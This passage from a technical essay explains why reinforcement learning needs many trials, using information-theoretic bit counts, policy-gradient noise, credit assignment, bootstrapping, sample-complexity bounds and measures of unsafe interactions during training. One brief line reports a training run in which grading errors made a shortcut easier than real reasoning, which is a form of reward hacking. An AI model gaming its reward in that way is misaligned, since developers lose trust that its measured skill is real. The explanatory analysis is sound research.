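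For someone worried about real-world harm, bits per attempt are more useful than Ord's factor, because the factor doesn't measure how many more attempts than demonstrations a learner needs. If a model writes answers ten times as long, the factor grows tenfold even though the number of attempts and the reward for each stay the same.

### Why the counts are only ceilings

Ord and Schulman both warn that these figures are only upper limits on what a model learns. For supervised learning, the limit can be far too high, because much of the information in a label may be useless. The digits of a stranger's phone number are hard to predict, so they carry many bits, but they don't help to predict the next phone number. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes the information that a dataset supplies from the information that a model absorbs. The supplied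 information grows with every example and includes the part that no model could ever predict. The paper counts information as absorbed only if it lowers the model's error on such data in general. Ord's 3 bits per token include both the information that a model absorbs and the information that it doesn't.

*sft v rl* credits the researcher Ahmad Beirami with a related objection, that much of the information in a written solution concerns wording and other choices that don't affect the result. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000. A correct solution written by someone else then provides log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information about which solutions are correct, whether it is 100 tokens long or 10,000. If the model already passes half the time, the written solution provides only 1 bit about correctness, no more than the reward for one attempt. Ord assumes this pass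 rate for the million-token tasks, so the huge factor disappears if only information about correctness is counted. The rest of the text may still teach the model things that help elsewhere.

Supervised learning has the advantage only when someone who already knows the answer supplies it. A model that finds its own correct solutions by trial, then trains on them as if they were labels, needs about 1,000 attempts for each one. According to the same post, this brings the information per attempt back below one bit.

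Grading errors lower the maximum information a reward can carry. If a grader misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a reward at a 50% pass rate carries 0.53 bits instead of 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the effect of grading errors on a common family of policy gradient methods. The outcome depends on the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When this difference is positive, grading errors mainly slow learning. When it is zero, the policy drifts, and when it is negative, the policy gets worse.

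The largest gap in the argument is that an episode contains information besides its reward. Suppose the latch has a visible bolt that moves one notch with each correct move, as long as all the earlier moves were correct. An arm that tracks the bolt can find the moves one at a time, in at most four attempts each, so it will open the latch within 20 attempts. A policy gradient that uses only the final reward still needs about 1,000 random attempts to succeed once. Zhao (2026) observes in *Why Code, Why Now* that a pass-or-fail reward doesn't show where or why a program failed, although a compiler can often point to the line with the error.

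Model-based methods learn from what the bolt does after each move, which is information about the environment. Schulman's proof doesn't cover this information, since it only limits what an update can reveal about the reward function. Schulman accepts that the limit of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradient methods.

### Thirteen parameters

Schulman's smallest adapter had 3 million parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, learns a short list of numbers v₁ to vᵤ and uses them to mix fixed random matrices Pᵢ into a correction for each weight matrix:

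W′ = W + UΣ(Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original weights and stay frozen. Many layers can share the same list, so the whole update can shrink to 13 numbers, or 26 bytes.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems, in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model went through the set three times, attempting each problem four times per pass, and received a reward for each exactly correct answer. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to predict the tokens of written solutions. They tried seven learning rates for each update size and averaged the results over three seeds.

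| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The supervised version needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the reinforcement learner. The result also shows that a model can store far less information than its attempts could supply. The 90,000 attempts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits about the reward, but 13 parameters of 16 bits each hold only 208 bits.

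Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution mixes useful steps with irrelevant details, and that a model uses capacity on both because it cannot tell them apart. Over many attempts, reward rises with the useful features but not with the irrelevant ones.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the headline suggests. Elsewhere, the paper lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from another group's evaluation. A 13-parameter version trained on a harder set scores 91.8%, which would be an improvement of under 4 points. On MATH500, a harder test, the same version improved from 64.6% to 74.6%.

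The paper also raises the possibility that the model had seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters for the same performance. Thirteen parameters could hardly store much mathematics, and one explanation in the paper is that the model already knew the mathematics and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

### Few bits about the right thing

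If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, its success with language models needs explaining. The researcher Beren Millidge offered an explanation in July 2026, in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. Millidge reports that reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of training steps. The gains are sometimes strong after only ten steps, whereas pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many.

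Millidge accepts the bit counts and even thinks they understate reinforcement learning's disadvantage, because generating a token is slower than processing one in existing text. But he argues that the few bits it provides concern the right objective. The reward depends on whether the model completed the task, which is what the developer wants to improve. Pretraining teaches the model to predict every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular task, so the extra information acts as noise for that task. Millidge compares reinforcement learning to a late cut in the learning rate during pretraining, which also reduces noise and can produce a sudden improvement.

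Millidge thinks this works only if the pretrained model is already close to a good policy, so that a few bits are enough to correct it. A learner that starts from nothing has to learn everything from its rewards. Millidge agrees that the shortage of bits is severe in that case, and that it explains why Atari learners needed so much play. Ord's view is compatible with this. In that view, reinforcement learning can produce great skill at a narrow task, but the low information leads to a lack of breadth.

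Some evidence fits the idea that the correction is small. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took models that reinforcement learning had improved and trained small adapters to imitate them. With just 100 randomly chosen problems, adapters less than half a percent of the model's size matched the improved models' accuracy on two mathematics tests, in all four pairs of models. Finding the correction was apparently the hard part, since copying it took so little data. The TinyLoRA scores are also consistent with a small correction.

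The rest of the explanation is conjecture, since Millidge labels the post speculative and reports no experiment. Each step also contains many attempts. Ten steps of the size used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero contain 5,120 attempts, and at 10,000 tokens per attempt the model writes about 51 million tokens. That is fast by the standards of pretraining, but it still takes thousands of trials.

Millidge's main evidence that the objective makes the difference is that reinforcement learning works better than supervised training on a model's own successful attempts. The REINFORCE formula casts doubt on this reading. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a baseline of zero, failed attempts contribute nothing, and the update for a given problem points in the same direction as a supervised update on the successful attempts. Any advantage must then come from elsewhere, such as learning from failures through a nonzero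 baseline, using fresh attempts for each update, or weighting problems differently. The comparison by Morris and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because their supervised model trained on solutions it had not written. An experiment that isolates the objective would have to give both methods the same attempts.

### Noisy updates

A policy gradient method uses a batch of attempts to estimate which way to change the policy. When the pass rate is low, this estimate is very noisy, which is a separate problem from the shortage of information.

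Suppose a learner makes 100 attempts per update. At a pass rate of 50%, it usually gets between 40 and 60 successes, so batches are similar. At a pass rate of 0.1%, about 90% of batches contain no success. Every attempt in such a batch has the same reward, so if the baseline is the batch average, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. Most of the other batches contain exactly one success, which gives a measured pass rate of 1%, ten times the true rate. The update then pushes the policy strongly towards whatever happened in that attempt, including its irrelevant details.

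Bits measure what an ideal learner could conclude from the data, while variance measures how much a particular method's updates fluctuate. An arm that keeps a list of failed sequences learns a little from each failure, but REINFORCE with a batch-average baseline learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt fails. A larger batch makes the update more reliable, with four times as many attempts halving the relative error, but it doesn't make any single attempt more informative.

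Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of the update, which they define as the squared length of the average update divided by its variance. For N attempts at one problem, with a pass rate p below 25% or above 75%, they find

signal-to-noise ratio < 4N · p(1 − p)

The analysis guarantees an average improvement only when the ratio is above 1. At a pass rate of 0.1%, reaching that level takes more than 250 attempts at the same problem, but developers typically use 16 to 64. The ratio also falls to zero as the pass rate approaches 100%, because a model that almost always succeeds has few failures to compare with its successes.

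*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this effect in the training of a language model. The team selected problems by pass rate and repeated the selection between major stages as the model improved. When learning stalled, the team could usually trace this to problems that were too easy, problems that were effectively impossible, or errors in the data or grading that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

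Removing all the sampling noise from a policy gradient would not make it as good as learning from labels. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) reports a version of the image-sorting comparison using handwritten digits and 100 seeds for each method. The network learned faster from labels than from right-or-wrong rewards. More guesses per image reduced the reward learner's errors, but only to the error rate of the exact policy gradient, which has no sampling noise and still made more errors than the supervised learner.

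The cause is the objective. A policy gradient increases the average probability p of a right answer, while standard supervised training increases the average of log p. Since

∇p = p · ∇ log p

the policy gradient for each image is the supervised gradient multiplied by p. For an image that the network gets right 1% of the time, only a hundredth of the supervised gradient remains, while at 90% nearly all of it does. Hard images therefore get too little weight, and they stay hard for longer. Osband changed the update to give more weight to unexpected successes and less to unexpected failures. This closed about half the gap to supervised learning on the digits without revealing a single label, so a good part of the gap in that test came from the update rule and not from the information missing from the reward.

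## Why so many trials are needed

A network that sorts handwritten digits takes one action per episode, but most uses of reinforcement learning involve many actions in a row, which adds reasons for needing a lot of data. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) treats supervised learning as the simplest case of reinforcement learning, with one action per episode, and names two difficulties that longer episodes add. The learner has to explore to gather information, and it has to allow for its own future errors when it decides what to do now. In training, it therefore has to find a success at all, work out which actions led to it, learn from estimates that are themselves wrong, and keep up with data that change along with the policy.

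### Finding the first success

Only one of the robot arm's 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences opens the latch, so random guessing takes 1,024 attempts on average. An arm that never repeats a failed sequence takes 512.5 on average, because the right one is equally likely to come up on any attempt from the first to the 1,024th. If the engineer demonstrates the right sequence once, the arm doesn't need to search for it.

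Suppose the arm finds out after each move whether it was right, and can try again immediately. Each move takes 2.5 tries on average, so all five take 12.5 tries, the same number of movements as two and a half attempts at the original task. The gap widens with more moves, because the options for each move multiply when feedback comes only at the end, instead of adding up. For a latch with ten moves, the search without repeats takes about 524,000 attempts on average, compared with 25 tries when feedback follows each move.

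The number of attempts this search takes depends on how the learner explores as well as on the task. Suppose the ten-move latch has the visible bolt from the earlier example, which shows how many moves were right before the first mistake. An arm that moves at random still needs about a million attempts on average. An arm that repeats the moves known to advance the bolt, then tries a new option for the next move, needs an average of 16.

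Many methods direct exploration by being optimistic about options they know little about. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for the simplest case, a repeated choice among several options with noisy rewards. The learner always picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √( 2 log(T²/δ) / N )

where N is the number of times it has tried that option, T the total number of rounds and δ a small tolerated probability of error. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as N grows. The learner therefore returns to an option either because it has paid well or because there is too little evidence to dismiss it. No such rule can speed up the search for the original latch, though, because nothing visible changes until the last move.

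### Working out what earned the reward

When the latch opens, all five moves must have been right. But in most tasks, only some of the actions in a successful episode helped, and others did nothing or got in the way. Working out which actions helped is the *credit assignment* problem.

Suppose a robot arm makes 100 moves per episode, each with two options, and scores a point for each right choice. If it sees the score for each move, it can learn all the right choices in one episode, since a zero means that the other option was right. If it sees only the total, a random policy scores about 50, give or take 5, and that variation hides the effect of any single move. For each move, the arm can compare its average total when it chose the first option with its average total when it chose the second. After 400 episodes, this comparison identifies the right option for about 98 of the 100 moves.

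The REINFORCE update works much like this, because it credits every action in an episode with the same advantage. A more systematic learner could solve the task in 101 episodes by playing one, then changing one move at a time and checking whether the total goes up or down. Seeing only the total reward makes the task harder, but a good part of the 400 episodes is due to the method.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study how much worse it is to see only the total. They give a method that learns from totals alone in at most about

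C · d · H³ / ε²

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. H is the *horizon*, the number of interactions in an episode, and ε is the largest tolerated shortfall from the best policy. The number d measures the complexity of the functions with which the learner represents values and rewards, which must be rich enough to fit the true ones. C, the coverability, is small if one fixed mix of situations includes a fair share of whatever any policy would encounter. None of these quantities enters exponentially, so a reward at the end does not by itself make learning hopeless.

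The same paper also describes a two-step task in which the learner knows in advance how the environment responds to every action, but the reward has a less convenient form. About d²/ε² episodes are enough when the learner sees a reward for each step, but the number grows exponentially in d when it sees only the total. The paper also describes how an obvious shortcut can fail. If the learner first fits a model of the step rewards to the totals and then explores with that model, in the worst case it gets stuck in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the model.

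### Learning from its own estimates

Q-learning corrects each value estimate with the help of another, the highest one in the next state. Using one's own estimates as targets in this way is called *bootstrapping*. It works because the true values satisfy the Bellman equation, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write as

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

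The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and γ is the discount factor. A learner that knew the environment exactly could start from any values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round would multiply the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.99, making that error 100 times smaller would take at most 459 rounds.

A real learner has only samples, so each target contains chance variation as well as the error in the next estimate. A bootstrapped target starts out wrong and improves only as the estimates used to compute it improve, whereas a correct label in supervised learning is right from the start.

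For the latch, this delay adds an average of 340 attempts after the first success. Suppose the arm chooses at random among options that look equally good, and updates its estimates in the order it makes the moves. The first success takes 1,024 attempts on average and gives a value only to the fifth move. The fourth move gains value the next time the arm gets the first four moves right, which takes another 256 attempts on average. The third, second and first moves then take 64, 16 and 4, which brings the total to 340. An arm that stores the successful episode and updates from the last move to the first can pass the value back to the start without further attempts.

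Errors travel back along the same path. Chen, Chi and colleagues analyse a version of Q-learning that explores optimistically. In their proof, the error in each step's estimate includes the next step's error, multiplied by at most 1 + 1/H, plus a new error, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Repeated multiplication increases an error by a factor of at most 2.72, but the H separate errors add up. If S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes, the guaranteed regret grows like √(SAH⁵K), while the best possible rate is √(SAH³K). The guarantee therefore requires H² times as many episodes as the optimum to reach a given accuracy, which is 25 times as many for five steps and 10,000 times as many for a hundred.

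### Data that change with the policy

In supervised learning, a single labelled example tests every rule the learner might choose. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, identify this as the reason why supervised learning gets by with so little data. Suppose there are |Π| candidate rules. For any one of them, the error rate measured on n examples is off by more than ε/2 with a probability of at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). To keep the probability that any rule is off by this much below δ, it is enough to have

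n = (2/ε²) · ln(2|Π|/δ)

The rule with the lowest measured error is then within ε of the best one. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner choosing among 1,024 rules needs about 2,100 examples. With a thousand times as many rules, it needs about 3,500, because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

An episode shows only what happened after the actions of the policy that produced it. Another policy might soon have acted differently, so one episode does not test every policy. If two policies have a 90% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps, they agree throughout a 50-step episode only 0.5% of the time. A learner that tests each policy with separate episodes therefore needs a number of episodes proportional to the number of policies, |Π|, rather than to its logarithm.

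If a simulator is available, Kearns and colleagues can avoid this by building *trajectory trees*. The simulator tries every action from the starting state, then every action from each resulting state, and so on. Every policy follows some path through the tree, so one tree tests them all, and the number of trees needed grows only with log |Π|. But with two actions, each tree has about 2ᴴ nodes. For tasks with discounted rewards, H is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards hardly matter. If rewards are at most 1, γ is 0.9 and the user tolerates an error of 1 (a tenth of the highest possible return), that is 29 steps and more than 500 million nodes. A learner can avoid most of this work by improving one policy in small steps and building only the branches it visits, but it may stop at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

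The data also shift during training. If there is a second latch behind the first, the arm gets experience only with the first until it learns to open it. After that, most of what it still has to learn concerns the second. A neural network uses the same parameters for both, so updates made for the second latch can make the arm worse at opening the first.

### Telling the causes apart

These problems can produce equally disappointing learning curves, but they call for different repairs. The mechanisms above suggest a separate test for each.

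| Cause | What the training run looks like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Every episode has the same low return, and the learner keeps visiting the same states | Start some episodes close to the goal, or add one demonstration |
| Credit assignment | Some episodes succeed, but updates from different batches disagree and progress is slow | Give rewards for intermediate steps and compare runs with similar numbers of successes |
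| Bootstrapping | Predicted values differ widely from the returns the policy then collects | Train on the returns of complete episodes instead of the learner's own estimates |
| Shifting data | The policy gets worse in situations it used to handle | Save the data from both periods and train a new copy of the network on all of it at once |

It makes sense to check exploration first, because if no episode has ever succeeded, there is no credit to assign and no reward for bootstrapping to pass back. Adding rewards for intermediate steps also makes successes easier to find, so this test can separate credit assignment from exploration only once successes are fairly common. Comparing predicted values with actual returns takes the least effort, because it needs only a few extra episodes and leaves the training unchanged. The predictions and returns have to be for the same policy, otherwise a shift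 in the data may look like a bootstrapping error.

Several causes can act together. For example, a learner that overestimates the value of a familiar route may stop exploring others. If it finds new routes when trained on complete returns instead of bootstrapped estimates, bootstrapping was limiting its exploration.

### How the number of trials grows

Theorists measure the difficulty of a task by the number of episodes that even the best method would need in the worst case. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, start from an older result for tasks about which the learner knows nothing useful in advance. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the learner wants to come within ε of the best policy in a set Π, there are cases where it needs at least about

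min( Aᴴ, |Π|, S·A ) / ε²

samples, even with a simulator. Three simple methods come close to this bound. One takes random actions and, for each policy, keeps only the episodes that happen to match it, counting each of them Aᴴ times. The next tries every policy in turn. The last learns what each action does in each state.

For the latch, none of these improves on trying every sequence. Aᴴ is 1,024, which is the number of possible sequences. If the state is the list of moves made so far, the arm has to choose among four options in each of 341 states, which makes 1,364 combinations of state and move.

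When the number of states is small, much better rates are possible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a model-based method needs at most about

S·A·H³ / ε²

episodes, and no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Here each step can earn a reward between 0 and 1, so the return can be as high as H, and the environment may follow different rules at each step. The cube looks alarming, but a fixed ε is a stricter demand in a longer task. With ten states, four actions and a tolerated shortfall of 10% of the highest possible return, the formula gives 20,000 episodes for a horizon of 5 and 200,000 for a horizon of 50. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show the growth and do not predict the cost of a particular project.) Ten times the horizon requires ten times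 as many episodes, which is far from exponential growth.

Both results apply to the latch, and they agree because S grows exponentially with the number of moves. With ten moves, there are about 1.4 million combinations of state and option. If the bolt were visible, the arm would need to track only which notch the bolt had reached, or that it had stopped moving, which makes 11 states and 44 combinations. The original latch is hard because every history of moves is a separate state, and nothing learned in one helps in another.

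### A good representation is not enough

Neural networks describe each state by a list of features and treat similar states alike, which can make the number of states matter less. However, *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that even with good features, learning can still require a very large number of trials.

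They assume d features whose weighted sum predicts the value of every action in every state, for every policy, with an error of at most η. If the learner could train on a fixed distribution of states, this would allow it to learn from a moderate amount of data. A reinforcement learner with the same features may still need at least about

min( S, 2ᴴ, exp(dη²/16) )

episodes to find a policy with half of the best possible return. For a task of 20 steps and an error of 0.1, about 22,000 features are enough to raise this to around a million episodes. For 40 steps, 44,000 features raise it to around a trillion.

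The proof uses a tree in which every state offers two actions, each leading to a new state, and only one of the states at the bottom holds a reward. A learner without hints has to search the bottom states one by one. Du and colleagues then give every state a random feature vector. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so exponentially many states can have features that barely overlap.

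At each level, the state on the path to the reward has a value of 1, and all others have a value of 0. If the weights for that level equal the features of the valuable state, the weighted sum is about 1 for that state and about 0 for every other. The features therefore predict the values well, but they would do so wherever the reward was, so the learner can't use them to find it.

Reinforcement learning can still need many trials even when its features describe the best policy perfectly. The best policy for the latch is just a list of five options, but finding it takes hundreds of attempts. Du and colleagues prove that the number of episodes still grows exponentially even when the right action also stands out from the wrong one by a clear margin in every state. In that case, simply imitating recordings of an expert would take only a moderate number of examples.

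The result holds even if the learner knows exactly where every action leads, so the difficulty of reaching new states is not the cause. Du and colleagues suggest the cause is that the learner doesn't know which states it needs to be accurate on. In supervised learning, the training data determine which inputs matter, but a reinforcement learner would already have to know a good policy to tell which states matter.

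How much this matters in practice depends on where the features come from. Du and colleagues argue that their example is not unusual, because almost any random set of features leads to the same difficulty in the tree. But a pretrained network's features may carry information about the goal, which random features don't, and the proof doesn't cover learners with that information. The size of the error also matters. If the features predict the best policy's values exactly and the environment is deterministic, an earlier method by Wen and Van Roy avoids the need for exponentially many trials.

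### When a long task is no harder than a short one

Long episodes seem to need more data partly because of how people measure performance. If each step can earn 1 point, an agent can lose 100 times as much reward on a 100-step task as on a single choice. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) therefore limits the total reward per episode to 1, whatever the horizon. This limit suits tasks like the latch, which give a reward only once.

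In 2018, the researchers Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes must still grow in proportion to the horizon under this limit. Wang and others refuted the conjecture two years later. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, then gave a practical method that needs about

S·A/ε² + S²·A/ε

episodes, with the horizon entering only through logarithms. For small ε, the first term dominates, and it equals the requirement for a task with one action per episode. The environment has to follow the same rules at every step, so that whatever the learner finds out at step 3 still holds at step 300. If the rules differ from step to step, the learner has to learn H sets of rules, and the number of episodes grows with H again.

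Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed even the logarithmic dependence on episode length. However, with S states and A actions, the number of episodes required grows like (S·A) raised to a power proportional to S. For ten states and four actions, that is about 10¹⁶ episodes if the power is exactly ten, so the result is of theoretical interest only. All of these results are stated in episodes, and a longer episode still contains more interactions, which matters if each interaction could break something.

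Knowing something about the right policy can help as much as having few states. If the engineer knows that at most one of the latch's five moves is not a push, only 16 of the 1,024 sequences remain. Jia and colleagues measure how much such knowledge helps with the *spanning capacity* of a set of policies, which is the largest number of combinations of state and action that the policies can reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. They analyse a similar set, in which each policy departs from a default action in a single state. The worst-case bound min(Aᴴ, |Π|, S·A) / ε² would allow the number of episodes to grow exponentially for this set, but about H³/ε² episodes are enough.

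With a simulator, an algorithm can learn in any environment without exponentially many samples if and only if the spanning capacity is small. Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not always enough, so Jia and colleagues also require a condition on how the policies overlap.

Some learners need many trials even with a simulator, however. Li studies tasks with few underlying situations but endlessly varied observations, such as camera images of the same few rooms. In these tasks, a learner that knows only a set of candidate policies may need exponentially many samples, even if the simulator can return to any earlier state. Well-chosen starting states alone don't solve this if the set may lack the best policy. Li's method avoids needing exponentially many samples when the learner has both the simulator and well-chosen starting states, and the set contains the best policy.

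### What no method can avoid

A lower bound applies to every possible method, so better algorithms cannot reduce the number of trials below it. Chen, Chi and colleagues prove the bound that matches S·A·H³/ε² using a task that looks almost trivial. In a simplified version, a machine earns 1 point per step until it breaks down or reaches 100 steps. Most options carry a 1% risk of breakdown at each step, but one carries a 0.9% risk. Always choosing the safer option earns 66.1 points on average, compared with 63.4 for the others.

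Any learner, however clever, needs tens of thousands of tries per option to tell a risk of 0.9% from one of 1%. The safer option can differ from step to step, so the learner has to make this comparison at each of the 100 steps. This part of the data requirement comes from randomness in the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a much better guarantee for the same method when the environment is nearly deterministic. Its total regret then stays around S·A·H², up to logarithmic factors, however long training continues.

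A learner also can't avoid searching when nothing indicates where the reward is. No arm without prior knowledge can open the latch in fewer than 512.5 attempts on average, and Du and colleagues' tree shows that even a learner with good features can face the same kind of search. A better algorithm can't shorten the search without more information, such as a visible bolt, a reward for each step, a demonstration or a smaller set of candidate policies.

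The million random attempts at a ten-move latch with a visible bolt, however, result from the exploration method, as do the 340 attempts Q-learning needs to pass one success back. The extra factor of H² in Q-learning's guarantee is not inherent in the task either. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a refined model-free method that reaches the best possible rate, though only after a long start-up phase. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, its guarantee becomes optimal after about S·A·H⁹ episodes, which is 78 million for ten states, four actions and five steps. The guarantee for an early model-based method becomes optimal after about 500,000 episodes, and the guarantee for their own method is optimal from the first episode.

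These figures compare proven guarantees, and a method may do better than its guarantee. They also apply only to tasks with a limited number of separate states, so we can't use them to work out how many of an Atari learner's 200 million frames a better algorithm could have saved. Model-free methods need less memory because they don't store a model of the environment. Even for small tasks, Chen, Chi and colleagues list as an open question whether these methods can keep that advantage and still match the best model-based methods when data are scarce.

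## Counting unsafe interactions during learning

Two robot arms can learn to open the latch equally well but do very different amounts of damage while learning. Suppose the first arm ignores the cost signal and tries random sequences until the latch opens. It bends 256 latches on average before its first success. The second arm also guesses, but after bending one latch it avoids the damaging option at the third move, so it never bends another. Both arms finish with the same five moves and an expected cost of zero.

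Researchers can't distinguish these arms by testing the finished policies. They have to record the harm from every interaction during training and add it up. They do this in several ways, and the choice can change which of two methods looks safer.

### Totals, rates and excesses

The most direct measure is the total number of unsafe events, meaning interactions with a cost above zero. The cost rate divides the total cost by the number of interactions, T:

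cost rate = (1/T) · Σₜ cₜ

A method with a low rate of unsafe events can still cause many of them if it needs many episodes to learn. Suppose one method needs 10,000 episodes to learn a task and has an unsafe event in 2% of them, while another needs 1,000,000 episodes and has an unsafe event in 0.1% of them. The first method causes 200 unsafe events and the second causes 1,000. The second is 20 times safer per episode, but it causes five times as many unsafe events because it needs 100 times as many episodes. Its rate would have to fall to 0.02% to match the first method's total. Needing less data is therefore a safety advantage in itself when trials take place in the real world.

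Other measures compare costs with the budget. Let Cₖ be the total cost of episode k, B the budget, and [x]₊ equal to x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. One way to sum the excess lets cheap episodes make up for expensive ones:

excess with cancellation = [ Σₖ (Cₖ − B) ]₊

The stricter way does not:

excess without cancellation = Σₖ [ Cₖ − B ]₊

Suppose the budget is 25 and the costs of successive episodes alternate between 0 and 50. If cancellation is allowed, each episode that is 25 under the budget offsets one that is 25 over, so there is no violation. Otherwise, every second episode adds 25 to the total violation, which averages 12.5 per episode.

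The table compares this alternating learner with a steady one that has a cost of 25 in every episode. Both train for 100 episodes of 1,000 interactions, and each unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. The alternating learner's unsafe interactions are consecutive within each episode, while the steady learner never has two in a row.

| Measure | Steady learner | Alternating learner |
|---|---|---|
| Total unsafe events | 2,500 | 2,500 |
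| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Excess with cancellation | 0 | 0 |
| Excess without cancellation | 0 | 1,250 |
| Longest run of unsafe interactions | 1 | 50 |

Recent theory uses both kinds of sum. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, let amounts below the threshold cancel excesses above it. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, don't allow this cancellation. They also apply the threshold to each interaction, so a step below it can't make up for one above it, even within an episode.

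The stricter sum can still miss harm because Zuo and colleagues compare the threshold with an action's mean cost, not its actual cost on each use. If the threshold is 0.1, an action that injures someone in 5% of its uses, with a cost of 1 per injury and 0 otherwise, has a mean cost of 0.05 and never counts as a violation.

The total violation also depends on which episodes are counted. In each round, the algorithm by Liu and colleagues runs one full episode with its current policy, plus a set of shorter exploratory trials that each end in a random action. A ten-step task takes 21 trials and 120 interactions per round in total, but only the 10 interactions of the full episode count towards the violation. The paper states this openly, but a reader who looks only at the headline guarantee will miss it.

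Neither sum includes costs that stay within the budget. A learner that incurs a cost of 24 in each of 10,000 episodes has no violation on either measure, even though it has had 240,000 unsafe interactions.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds two measures for learners that repeatedly go over the budget and come back under it. Violation frequency is the share of training rounds in which the average cost exceeds the budget, and time to safety is the number of rounds the learner takes to get back under it. These are useful for studying recovery, but violation frequency leaves out the first 30% of training, when the policy is least trained. It also treats a round slightly over the budget the same as one far over it.

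### The case for the cost rate

Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate in 2019 as one of three measures for Safety Gym, alongside the final policy's return and cost. Some earlier papers had compared cost curves by eye, looking for fewer or smaller spikes, and others had counted how often a learner entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues wanted a measure that covers everything the learner did during training, not just its behaviour in separate tests.

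They argue that the cost rate corresponds directly to safety, since a lower rate means fewer unsafe interactions, and that it allows comparisons between runs of unequal length. It includes costs within the budget, because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk whether or not they exceed a threshold. The cost rate is also easy to compare with the budget. If episodes last L interactions on average, the average training episode stayed within the budget when

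cost rate · L ≤ B

Safety Gym's experiments used episodes of 1,000 interactions and a budget of 25, so the limit was a cost rate of 0.025.

A lower rate means fewer unsafe interactions only when runs are equally long, as the example with 200 and 1,000 events shows. Ray and colleagues concede that a much longer run could "average away" bad behaviour early in training, and that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly better.

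Another weakness of their rule for ranking training runs is that any run whose final policy meets the budget ranks above every run whose final policy does not. A learner that did enormous damage during training but ended at a cost of 24 would therefore rank above a cautious one that ended at 26.

The experiments covered 18 environments in which a simulated robot moves to a target, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Each unsafe interaction counted as 1, whether the robot brushed against a vase or hit a moving object. Two simple robots trained for 10 million interactions and a four-legged one for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment.

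The table gives the results relative to PPO. Both PPO and TRPO, a related method, ignored the costs. The Lagrangian versions adjust a penalty on cost as they learn, and CPO (constrained policy optimization) tries to keep the policy within the budget after every update.

| Method | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
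| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

PPO-Lagrangian's final violation was 2.6% of PPO's, but its cost rate over training was 24.5% of PPO's. Anyone who looked only at the final violation would greatly underestimate the number of unsafe interactions during training.

The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much worse the method behaved early on. Violation counts only the cost above the budget of 25 per episode, while the cost rate counts all of it. If PPO had a cost of 100 in every episode, a method with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode would score 0% on violation and 25% on cost rate.

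The constrained methods had lower costs but also lower returns. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned practically no return but still had unsafe interactions, with a cost rate 21.8% of PPO's. Ray and colleagues expect model-free methods that don't store past interactions to remain limited in this respect, because they have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

### Unsafe interactions in a row

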